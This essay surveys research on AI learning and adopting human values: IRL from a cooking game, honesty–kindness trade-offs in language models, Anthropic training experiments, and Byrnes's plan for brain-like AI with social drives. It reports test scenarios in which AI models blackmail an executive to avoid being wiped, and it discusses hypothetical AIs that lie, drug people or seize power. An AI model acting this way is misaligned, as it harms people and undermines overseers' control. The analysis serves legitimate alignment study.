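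The benefit of active learning also depended on the source of the noise. Bayesian active learning handled the case where a person wavered only when two patients seemed almost equally deserving. When a person's weights varied from one answer to the next, active learning helped only if the variation was small. Active learning lost most of its advantage when it was based on the wrong kind of rule, such as a weighted sum for someone who used a short series of yes-or-no questions.

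These respondents were programs, so the results show how instability would affect a learner, but not how common it is in people. Priya's case still shows why it matters whether an AI learns judgements or the process that produces values. An AI that treated her change of mind as noise might average her answers and give working hours half their original weight, a view she never held. Her change of mind is a small example of G operating, because an experience (ten hard questions) changed what she cared about. An AI that had learned G might have predicted that change.

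If an AI is going to adopt Priya's values and act on them, someone also has to decide whether her second view corrected a mistake or she was just tired of thinking about hours. Her answers alone would not be enough to decide this, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington went beyond prediction by building agents that acted on what they had learned from people. The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic on average, because earlier research had found Latinos in the US to be more collectivist.

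The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each controlled a chef who had 60 seconds to cook onion soup and earned 10 points for every bowl. A computer-controlled chef worked in the other half of the kitchen and had to walk much further for onions. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a "bridge" between the two halves, but this took time and earned the participant no points.

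In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant in that round but not in later ones, and it was modest compared with the variation within each group. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the gap as 0.40 standard deviations and reports that gender, age, race and political views together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. So an agent that copied either group's average would be a poor guide to how most people in that group share.

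The researchers used IRL to infer a reward function for each group from what players did after picking up an onion. The 2023 version reports 2,958 of these episodes, and the player shared the onion in 476 of them. The reward function was a small neural network that took in 18 numbers describing the kitchen, such as how far the chef was from the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge. Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the player's own pot. The one inferred from Latino players put a higher value on an onion on the bridge, and on the other chef holding one.

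To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues calculated

sharing ratio = average reward while sharing / average reward while cooking

They did this in the original kitchen and in six new layouts, some making helping easier and others making it harder. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher ratio in every layout, so the difference between the learned reward functions persisted under a small distribution shift. But the ratio measures how rewarding the agent finds each activity, and even an agent trained on players who never shared had a ratio above zero, because carrying an onion anywhere involves some of the same features as sharing one.

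In the second, more ambitious test, each AI had to decide at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The AI and the poorer agent both had random expenses averaging 1.2 units per step. The AI's income averaged 1.25 units, so it barely broke even, while the poorer agent received only 0.25. The AI trained on Latino players gave more often than the one trained on White players, and both AIs tended to give when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out of money.

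The researchers did the hardest part of this prediction themselves, although it looks like the kind that premise 3 describes. They decided that "the other agent has an onion" was an instance of "the other agent has the resource", and carried its value over from the kitchen to the money game. Whether people treat giving away money like giving away onions is much of what we would want an AI to find out. The researchers also did not check whether Latino participants would actually give more in the money game. They cite research showing that Maasai men in East Africa play an economic game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A Maasai player's generosity in one setting might therefore be a poor guide to his generosity in another.

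The agents act on the inferred values because the researchers programmed them to maximise the learned reward function. Programming them this way would work equally well with a reward function learned from misers, and it doesn't show that understanding people gives a machine any reason to act as they do.

The result most relevant to the process that produces human values came from the human players. In the second round, everyone moved to the disadvantaged side of the kitchen. A computer-controlled chef helped half of them, chosen at random, and ignored the rest. In the third round, the players returned to the easy side. Those who had been helped shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before.

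Here people's behaviour changed after an experience, and random assignment makes it likely that the experience caused the change. It may have made them more generous, and it may also have shown some of them what the bridge was for, since the initial training concentrated on cooking and delivering soup. But according to Oliveira and colleagues, the agents learned only from the first round, so they could not learn either effect. A reward function like theirs also doesn't take into account whether somebody helped the player a minute ago. To study G, the researchers could give a learner the players' experiences as well as their actions, then test whether it predicts how a new experience will change the players.

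### Measuring how language models balance honesty and kindness

Language models already choose between competing values whenever somebody shows them a bad poem. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured this with a theory of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people in 2020. In that theory, a speaker scores each possible remark by

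total = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

Information is high if the listener will work out the truth. Kindness is high if the listener will think well of their own work. Presentation is high if the speaker will seem to have the balance of honesty and kindness they want to project. The three ω's are the weights on these terms.

Suppose Tom has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five. The scores below are invented and leave out presentation. The information score is the logarithm of the chance that Tom will realise the cake deserves one star, and the kindness score is the number of stars he will think it got.

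| Remark | Information | Kindness | Total if honesty counts for 80% | Total if they count equally | Total if kindness counts for 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It was terrible" | −0.22 | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | −1.05 | 2.4 | −0.36 | **0.68** | 1.71 |
| "It was good" | −3.91 | 4.0 | −2.33 | 0.04 | **2.42** |

A speaker's choice of remark is evidence of how they weight their goals. Yoon and colleagues found that people who were trying to be both kind and informative used indirect remarks about bad work, such as "not amazing", more often. Even people told to be informative put a weight of 0.62 on self-presentation.

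Murthy and colleagues gave similar scenes, each with eight possible remarks, to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. By default, the versions that reasoned before answering favoured information over kindness. Telling a model to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the weight it gave each goal in the expected direction, but more sharply than the same instruction did in people. People asked to be kind apparently keep some concern for the truth, whereas these models came closer to dropping one goal for the other.

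This is useful evidence about how models and people differ in balancing values, which an accuracy score alone would miss. But the weights describe the answers in the terms of a human theory. Two systems can have the same weights for different reasons, as Miriam, Ana and Chloe did with the vaccine.

The experiment also mixed prediction with choice. In one version, the model had to predict what a named speaker would be most likely to say to Tom. Other versions put the model itself in the scene, which is closer to asking for its own choice. Comparing these versions would be a simple test of whether a model's conduct matches its forecasts, but the comparison with people averaged the versions.

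Murthy and colleagues also trained smaller open models on human or artificial feedback and measured the weights during training. They tested all eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. So a model's "values", in this sense, depend heavily on what it learned before anyone tried to shape them. This finding about how training produces a machine's dispositions may have little to do with how childhood produces a person's.

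### Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested adoption more directly. In one of its fictional scenarios, an AI that works with a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The AI can blackmail him or let him go ahead. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. As in the freezer test, the system has to give up something it has a reason to want in order to do the right thing.

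Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did the wrong thing in 22% of these tests, and ignorance does not seem to be the reason. Before choosing blackmail, an AI quoted in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reasoned that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", so it had a fair idea of how people would judge the act.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training the model to behave better. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

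| Training material | Amount | Rate of wrong actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

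Thousands of examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation as the test had only a small effect. Adding good reasons to the examples had a much larger effect. Conversations in which the AI gives advice did just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although they were less like the test, because the dilemma is the user's and the AI only talks to them, while in the test the AI has the dilemma and can act.

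The topic of the advice was not enough by itself. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model did the wrong thing 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the reasons caused the improvement. But in the third row of the table, the AI behaved well in both sets of examples and the main difference was how it explained itself, which makes the reasons a good candidate.

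A model might score low on the blackmail test only because it had learned to recognise that kind of test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best overall, while the models trained on cases like the test improved less, despite their much larger datasets. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. In terms of the scoring rule, training on cases like the test apparently taught Sonnet 4.5 what to do about Kyle but did little to raise w.

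The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large enough collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The researchers think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, where fictional AIs often behave badly. Sonnet 4 also did worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

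If this is right, the blackmail came partly from prediction. The model treated the emails as the opening of a thriller and continued the story in the usual way. Prediction and choice are harder to separate in a language model than in the freezer program, because a language model learns to act by first learning to predict text. Stories about better AIs would then work by changing what the model expects an AI to do.

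Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution "without internalizing it", which is close to the difference between prediction and adoption. They compared models' recall of facts about the constitution with their answers to open questions and how often the models chose blackmail. Models that recalled more also tended to behave better. However, the models had been trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately.

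On open questions, models gave answers closer to the constitution when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". They had learned to describe a character's values somewhat better than to present those values as their own, and even Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A model's claims about its values are weaker evidence than its behaviour, but comparing answers to the two questions is an easy way to find a case where a model has learned to predict values better than it has learned to hold them.

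The "why" in this research means reasons for acting, such as the fact that blackmail violates someone's privacy. In the earlier notation, teaching a model these reasons moves it from J towards V. G would explain how people come to care about privacy. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor the researchers who worked on self-driving cars, kidneys, onions and cakes recovered that process or any large part of it. A constitution is one product of that process. It records what a company's staff want an AI to value, which their own genes, upbringing and arguments have already shaped.

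### How far the training carries over

Reasons may work partly by indicating which values a set of examples is meant to express. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could then acquire different values, depending on the documents. Several sets of values fitted the examples, just as several fitted the same choice in the problem of the three women and the vaccine. An observer therefore could not tell from a model's good behaviour on the examples which values it had acquired.

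Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those documents. This effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did not differ substantially from models trained on documents about misaligned ones. OpenAI calls these early negative results and thinks other versions of the method may do better.

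Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models and documents, and either could explain the disagreement. Another difference is that the Anthropic team chose later training that itself aimed to make the model harmless, which is a much gentler test than training that rewards a model for solving hard problems by any method that works. The Anthropic team says its techniques would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training encouraged cheating.

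In December 2026, seven months after that study, Lindsey (2026) wrote in the Anthropic *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier figures, which come from older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey's assessment suggests that the drop from 22% to 1% may reflect something narrower than a general concern for people like Kyle.

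Whether a model holds human values or only predicts human judgements may also become harder to check by reading what the model writes. The reasons that worked so well in training were explanations addressed to a reader, and a model can learn to give better explanations without making its choices depend on them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The interpretability team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

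Such methods could eventually provide a better test of adoption. Researchers could look inside the program that runs the cold store for its forecast that people would disapprove of hiding the freezer's failure. They could then weaken that forecast without changing anything else, and see whether the program still reported the failure.

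## Whether the same process would give a machine human values

A machine could know how people come to care about each other and still not care about anyone, so engineers might do better to build one that goes through a similar process itself. Turner and Pope, who published shard theory, argue that alignment researchers have neglected their best evidence. Humans are the only known general intelligences that come to care about others, so whatever brain process causes this is the only method known to work.

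The argument supports copying the process that produces human values only if three more premises are true. People must really care about others, not just behave as if they did. Researchers must be able to find and reproduce the parts of the process that matter. And the machine must end up caring about people.

People do care about others, but most care a great deal about a few, care much less about strangers, and wish some people harm. The premise about what the machine would care about is weaker. The process leads humans to care mainly about humans, so it might lead AIs to care mainly about AIs. An AI would also have no human body or childhood, might think a thousand times faster than its makers, and could end up with more power than any human has held. Any of these differences could change the result.

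Turner replies to objections of this kind that planes fly although nobody bred them for flight. Engineers worked out how wings produce lift and built them without copying feathers. Likewise, someone who understood how caring develops could reproduce the important parts without repeating evolution. This is a good answer to the claim that the process can't be copied. But aircraft designers can measure lift in a wind tunnel, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a machine would stay kind if it had power over everyone.

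In the discussion under *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one contributor argued that researchers should find out why we trust some humans instead of treating that trust as a black box. Another pointed out that nobody proposes using children or chimpanzees to supervise AIs, and called the gap between early social behaviour and the hard part of alignment "pretty massive".

### Which drives to copy

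In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) tries to turn the human example into a plan. He imagines that somebody has discovered how the cortex and related areas produce intelligence and built a "brain-like" AI that keeps learning from reward as a person does. The AI is already powerful, and it lies and cheats whenever that brings more reward. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. Byrnes imagines the programmers asking him what reward function to write, and he looks for an answer in the innate drives that sometimes make people kind.

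Byrnes defends this starting point by arguing that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, and if people can't, no plan will work anyway. But people usually achieve good things in large numbers, while arguing with and restraining each other. Even if eight billion people could bring about a good future together, we would have little reason to trust one of them to do it alone. Byrnes expects his favourite version of the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse.

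Byrnes would give an AI two of the four social rewards he describes in people, sympathy reward and approval reward, and leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for picking fights with them. Maya's reward was the product of the other person's friendliness, importance and apparent pleasure, and a rival's friendliness was negative. Programmers could prevent an AI from ever enjoying anyone's suffering by keeping friendliness positive, for example by never letting it fall below 0.1. If a rival's importance is 1 and his pleasure is 0.8, the AI would then get a reward of +0.08, where Maya got −0.4.

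Byrnes thinks such an AI could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim, but he worries that removing one emotion could damage the others. In his theory, Maya feels for Owen by briefly activating concepts that she learned from her own feelings. An AI that had never felt anger might have nothing to activate when it met an angry man. It might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Alternatively, it could watch people until it formed concepts of their emotions, and programmers could then find those concepts in its network and label them. Byrnes leans towards this option, although nobody has a full model of human emotions to guide the labelling.

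He sees no use for loneliness, lust, play or the wish to be feared in an AI. He would also leave out love, because he thinks it works on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval. He would tune the AI to care about people and not animals, and he expects it to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. People mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, so chickens and other farmed animals may get little protection.

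### Why sympathy needs a restraint

Suppose an AI looks after Walter, who spends his mornings on a crossword that frustrates him. If the AI has only sympathy reward, it wants Walter to feel good, and a heroin drip would make him blissful. A sufficiently capable AI would ignore his wishes, strap him down, start the drip and resist anyone who tried to remove it. Byrnes adds that the AI might eventually kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

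Approval reward would restrain the AI much as it restrains people, because Walter and his daughter would be furious. Byrnes thinks it also has a deeper effect in people, leading them to take pride in being a certain kind of person, such as one who tells the truth and respects other people's choices.

He wants an AI to have this pride because he can't think of a safe goal for an AI that pursues a single outcome regardless of the consequences. For example, an AI that only wanted people to be pleased with its answers would tell them what they liked to hear, or, if it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, would do best by taking over the world and brainwashing them.

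Byrnes finds the effects of approval reward harder to predict than those of sympathy reward, and the effects of both together harder still. He has spent a long time thinking about three ways the combination could fail, and presents two of them as arguments between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides.

### Caring about the wrong things

An AI that looks after Walter has to recognise that his feelings count. It might fail to, and be as indifferent to him as most people are to bacteria. Or it might care about his granddaughter's teddy bear as well, and spend money on the bear's comfort that could have paid for Walter's physiotherapy.

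Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, voices and soft touch settle the clear cases of what people regard as a being rather than a thing, while culture and experience settle many of the others. A man may regard bees as little machines until his friends start to care about them. Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East generally experienced realistic images as alive until around 1300–800 BC, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit one another. If he is right, the boundary between beings and things moved a long way with little genetic change.

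Sympathy reward also gives people a reason to look away from suffering, so an AI with that reward would have a reason to stop taking Walter's feelings into account whenever he was in pain and it could do little to help.

Engineers have more control than evolution had. Software can already recognise human faces and speech, so engineers could build better detectors than a brainstem's and test them on awkward cases. But they can test only the cases they think of, and a company might later sell a doll that cries convincingly enough to compete with Walter for the AI's attention.

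### Good conduct and the balance of power

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether kindness and honesty depend on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out and feels ashamed. His pessimist points out that this picture comes to mind only because it could come true. An AI much cleverer than everyone around it could tell Walter lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains to make them adore it. The pessimist concludes that approval reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power but would not protect Walter.

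The optimist replies that people also care about approval they could never receive. Some imagine how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom nobody can brainwash. Byrnes also examined his own honesty and found that he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't much mind. Yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident he is right, and accepts that they will think less of him. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both.

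The pessimist suspects that such pride lasts only if people have some contact with others who could catch them out. People do start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments.

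A reader of Byrnes's notes suggested instead making an AI so averse to risk that it would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. If it values the payment at 0.9, control of the world at 1 and a failed rebellion at 0, it will cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 90%. Paying it more would raise this threshold, but a powerful enough AI could still pass it. Byrnes similarly warns in the notes that an AI that fears only getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan.

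He concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He illustrates two ways of developing with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because the people he admires love it, or he might love the taste first, come to admire other enthusiasts, and then take pride in being like them.

Byrnes doubts that the first way would make an AI honest. If an AI got a reward whenever Walter approved of it, it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because Walter reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes would rather start by giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he thinks explain his own honesty. He hopes that an AI with these drives would come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it.

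He admits that this is convoluted and that he does not fully understand how it works in people. It also relies heavily on one man's introspection. Many people love solving puzzles and still lie. Almost any intelligent AI would try to avoid confusion, whatever its goals, so Walter would be no safer unless the AI also came to take pride in telling him the truth.

### When the wish for pleasure wins slowly

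An AI with both rewards would have goals about outcomes, such as Walter's happiness, and standards for its own behaviour. Byrnes's pessimist worries that the goals would gradually override the standards. The AI might never break a social norm, but it could help to change the norms. For example, it could suggest easier crosswords, then more television, then a mild sedative, each time waiting until everyone found the last change normal, and after ten years Walter might ask for the drip.

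The optimist thinks this argument assumes the AI's standards are short-sighted. An AI that took pride in respecting people would notice that it was wearing down their judgement and object to its own behaviour. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single dominant AI could look ahead.

The optimist also argues from the extremes. If sympathy reward is strong enough, the AI forces pleasure on everyone, and if it is weak enough, it has no effect. Somewhere in between, it should do some good without crushing everything else. The pessimist says this isn't airtight but accepts it. A simple scoring rule suggests that the pessimist gave in too easily:

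score = s × Walter's pleasure − cost

Here s is the strength of sympathy reward. The penalty is 1 for the trouble of helping Walter and 20 for violating the AI's own standards. All the numbers are invented.

| What the AI does | Walter's pleasure | Cost | Score if s = 0.05 | Score if s = 0.15 | Score if s = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves Walter alone | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
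| Helps with the crossword | 10 | 1 | −0.5 | **0.5** | 2 |
| Starts the drip | 100 | 20 | −15 | −5 | **10** |

The AI helps with the crossword if s is between 0.1 and about 0.21, so the optimist is right that a good setting exists. But suppose the AI invents a drug that gives Walter ten times as much pleasure. Now it prefers the drip to leaving him alone whenever s is above 0.02, and it doesn't choose the crossword at any setting. Programmers could find the right strength of sympathy in testing and see it become dangerous as the AI grew more capable. They could avoid this by making the AI's objection absolute or making it grow with the pleasure, but they would have to know how to build such an objection.

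Byrnes now thinks the problem is not hopeless in principle, but nobody knows the right balance. He takes some encouragement from humans, since normal people would not force others into a machine that gave them endless pleasure. The pessimist in his account suspects humanity may be heading toward that outcome anyway, only more slowly.

### Why a loving upbringing is not enough

People who hear about these difficulties sometimes ask why we don't just raise an AI in a loving human family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, giving them affection and gentle discipline from birth, and that these stories often end with somebody losing a limb. Nor would a loving family have much effect on a rock. Children respond to kindness as they do because of inborn machinery. Byrnes draws here on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that programmers would have to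 build this response into an AI on purpose. Byrnes's own formula is roughly

suitable social instincts + suitable experience = an AI that cares about people

and a good family can provide only the experience.

The influence of an AI's upbringing might not last. Grown children who move to a distant city often drop habits that their parents worked hard to teach them. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its upbringing ended, so its experiences in the wider world could undo much of what it was taught. Byrnes still thinks childhood matters, because people from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect does terrible damage. Early experience might matter even more for an AI that could make its first wishes permanent by rewriting its own code.

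Speed is another problem. If a brain-like AI ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week. But 5,000 hours of conversation with a family would take about 30 weeks, even if nobody slept, and competitors who skipped this step would finish much sooner. Byrnes suggests that the AI could watch speeded-up videos instead, with labels to show which people deserve admiration. However, people in videos don't react to the AI, so Byrnes expects the videos to develop its sympathy but not its wish for approval, which would still require talking to live humans.

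Even if a machine could be brought up successfully, its designers would still have to decide what kind of character it should have. In *Variable Value Alignment by Design; averting risks with robot religion*, White proposes building robots that acquire values through human-like development, but notes that people who develop this way champion different ideals. White contrasts St Augustine's lifelong devotion to timeless ideals with the more common tendency to adapt to prevailing norms, and suggests designing robots of both kinds.

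### Copying the worst of human nature

A faithful copy of the human process would include self-interest, ambition and cruelty. Slave traders and torturers had much the same innate drives as everyone else, though other people could at least try to stop them. Byrnes agrees that nobody should copy these drives uncritically, and he lists bloodlust and status-seeking among the things to leave out.

Copying the full set of human drives would be dangerous, but editing the set weakens the argument for copying the process. Humans are evidence that the complete set can produce people who care about others. Nobody has met a person with a normal wish for approval and no capacity for spite, so nobody knows how such a person would turn out.

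Some harmful human traits may also be hard to separate from the good ones. Byrnes wants approval reward to make an AI honest and respectful, but the same reward drives people to seek status and enforce norms. A reader of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) observed that people punish even harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Byrnes's answer is to choose whom the AI admires, since people take their norms from those they admire. The AI's norms would then depend heavily on who made that choice.

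Turner thinks the process is less fragile than this suggests, and imagines a double of you who grew up with the innate responses to scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. You and your double could still get along, perhaps by giving spiders one part of the galaxy and rabbits another. This seems right for a difference in taste, but it would be much harder to reach a deal with a double who had no sympathy for other people, because you could not count on him to keep it.

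### What psychopathy suggests about the process

Some people have psychopathy, which Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) describe in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* as a pattern that includes manipulation, callous disregard for others' rights, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. These traits lie on a continuum, so any estimate of how many people have psychopathy depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

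*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%. The estimate was only 1.2% when psychopathy was measured with the standard clinical checklist. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a review from July 2026, still uses both figures. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied several definitions to personality questionnaires from 682 people and estimated the prevalence at about 0.55%, or roughly four people. A reasonable guess is that about one person in a hundred has the severe form of psychopathy.

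Chinchilla and colleagues cite a study in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population of Great Britain but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. Their rate per person was about 30 times that of everyone else.

Societies survive a failure rate of 1% because the other 99% of people can restrain those affected. But if a company trained one AI and ran a million copies, they would all have the same character, so if one were callous, all of them would be. The AI would also differ from any human far more than a person with psychopathy differs from other people, so its chance of turning out callous could be much higher than 1%. On the other hand, its designers could choose its drives, which parents cannot do for their children.

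Studies of twins help to show which part of the process varies. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, studied low empathy, lack of remorse and shallow emotion in children. In their larger sample, of 13,486 British seven-year-olds, the correlation between twins on these traits was 0.65 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal ones. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so a rough estimate of the influence of genes is twice the difference:

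genes = 2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56

shared environment = 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09

everything else = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

The shared environment is whatever, apart from genes, makes children in the same family more alike. "Everything else" includes experiences that only one twin has and measurement error. The full model gave similar figures of 59%, 7% and 34%. In a smaller American sample from poorer neighbourhoods, genes accounted for 51% of the variation and the shared environment for none.

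These results support Byrnes's view that a loving home can't replace the right innate drives. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, a 2023 study of 1,842 adult twins, also supports this view. Twins who remembered harsh parenting were more likely to be manipulative, erratic and antisocial, but no more likely to be emotionally callous.

Upbringing may still matter for some children. Tomlinson and colleagues found that individual experiences had more influence on callousness in anxious children, which fits the theory that some children become callous in response to adversity. *Parental attachment and emotional intelligence mediates the effect of childhood maltreatment* cites research that links callousness to strict or uncaring homes and to severe early deprivation. Twin studies provide little evidence about such extremes because most of the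 families in them are fairly ordinary, and an AI's early life would be far stranger than any of these childhoods.

The twin studies also don't identify the circuits that differ in callous children, which a programmer would need to know. Byrnes plans to look for clues in research on personality. He thinks people differ largely because their innate drives have different strengths, and he wants to work out which strengths produce someone who seeks the truth and respects other people's wishes. Until somebody does, a programmer could copy the general design of the human process and still not know which strengths would produce someone like Ruth, who returned the wallet for its owner's sake, rather than a con man.

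### How far this applies to language models

Byrnes designed his plan for brain-like AI, in which a reward function shapes learning from the beginning. Today's language models acquire most of their concepts by predicting text, and companies train them with rewards only afterwards. The models have no innate detectors for faces, and no feelings of hunger or pain from which to learn what Walter feels. The figures for psychopathy don't apply to language models either, since they describe variation among human brains.

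The worry about approval seems to apply to machines too. Companies often reward models for answers that people rate highly, which resembles learning virtues from the people one wants to please. A model trained this way could also learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. The worry about power doesn't depend on brain-like design either. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that modern AI systems "remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutional structures" that apply to people.

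Language models may also have a source of good behaviour that Byrnes's plan doesn't use. Millions of people have written down what they admire and why, and models learn from this writing before they receive any reward. The experiments at Anthropic suggest that further training on reasons for good conduct can then improve a model's behaviour without any copy of the human drives. Such a model learns from the products of the human process without going through it. Humans are therefore only weak evidence of how the model would turn out, because no person has ever come to care about others just by reading.

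## Whether the origin of a value gives a reason to keep it

Imagine an AI that has learned how genes, experience and culture give people their values, and that cares about people as much as anyone could ask. It has to decide what to do about a laboratory that keeps chimpanzees in cages. It knows that most people in the country don't object, and it can explain why. Selection favoured ancestors who put their own kind first, and parents and teachers treated the cages as normal. To get from this explanation to a decision, the AI would need an argument such as:

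1. The generating process led people to accept the cages.
2. An AI should act on whatever values the generating process produces.
3. Therefore, the AI should accept the cages.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second line, because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". However much detail we add about brains and history, the first line is still a claim about what happened, while the third is a claim about what ought to happen.

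The second line is also hard to believe, because the same process once led many people to accept slavery. "An AI should do what people would want after thinking it over" is more plausible, but it is another "ought", and it gives a reason to act on people's values that doesn't depend on how they acquired them.

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley avoids the gap by changing what "should" means. When he writes that people should do something, he usually means that they tend, for evolutionary reasons, to judge that they should. Sometimes he means that a design would please its customers. Both are factual claims, but an engineer who builds the design also assumes that the customers ought to be pleased. That assumption is safe for a kettle but riskier for an AI with power over beings who are not its customers, such as chimpanzees.

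The origin of a value doesn't by itself give a reason to reject it either. Selection favoured parents who cared for their children, but this doesn't show that parents are wrong to care. That conclusion needs a further premise, which some philosophers have tried to supply with evolutionary debunking arguments. These arguments use the origin of our values to question whether we are justified in holding them.

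### Street's dilemma for realists

The best-known of these arguments comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. It is aimed at realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks about them, or would think after reflection. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. A realist must hold either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it led people towards them.
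3. If there is no relation, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. The claim that selection led people towards the truths is bad science.

To support the first premise, Street points to the widespread approval of helping relatives and returning favours. A species that felt bound to attack its young would soon die out. She thinks people inherit simple tendencies, such as feeling drawn to protect a child, rather than whole moral judgements. These tendencies influence the judgements, which vary mostly with culture and upbringing. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and our considered morality would probably reflect that. She admits that this history is speculative, and her argument assumes it is roughly right.

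The second premise just lists the options. To support the third, Street argues that a realist who denies any relation is like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat, which could get there only by luck.

The fourth premise needs more defence because realists have an appealing explanation of their own. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Just as a reflex makes us pull our hand away from a hot stove, the judgement that we should return a favour makes us return it. Both responses helped our ancestors reproduce, and returning favours would have helped them whether or not the judgement was true. Noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, but it is unclear how detecting an independent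 moral truth would help it survive. Street's explanation also covers the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than insiders. A realist who thinks this tendency is wrong can't say that people acquired it by detecting a truth.

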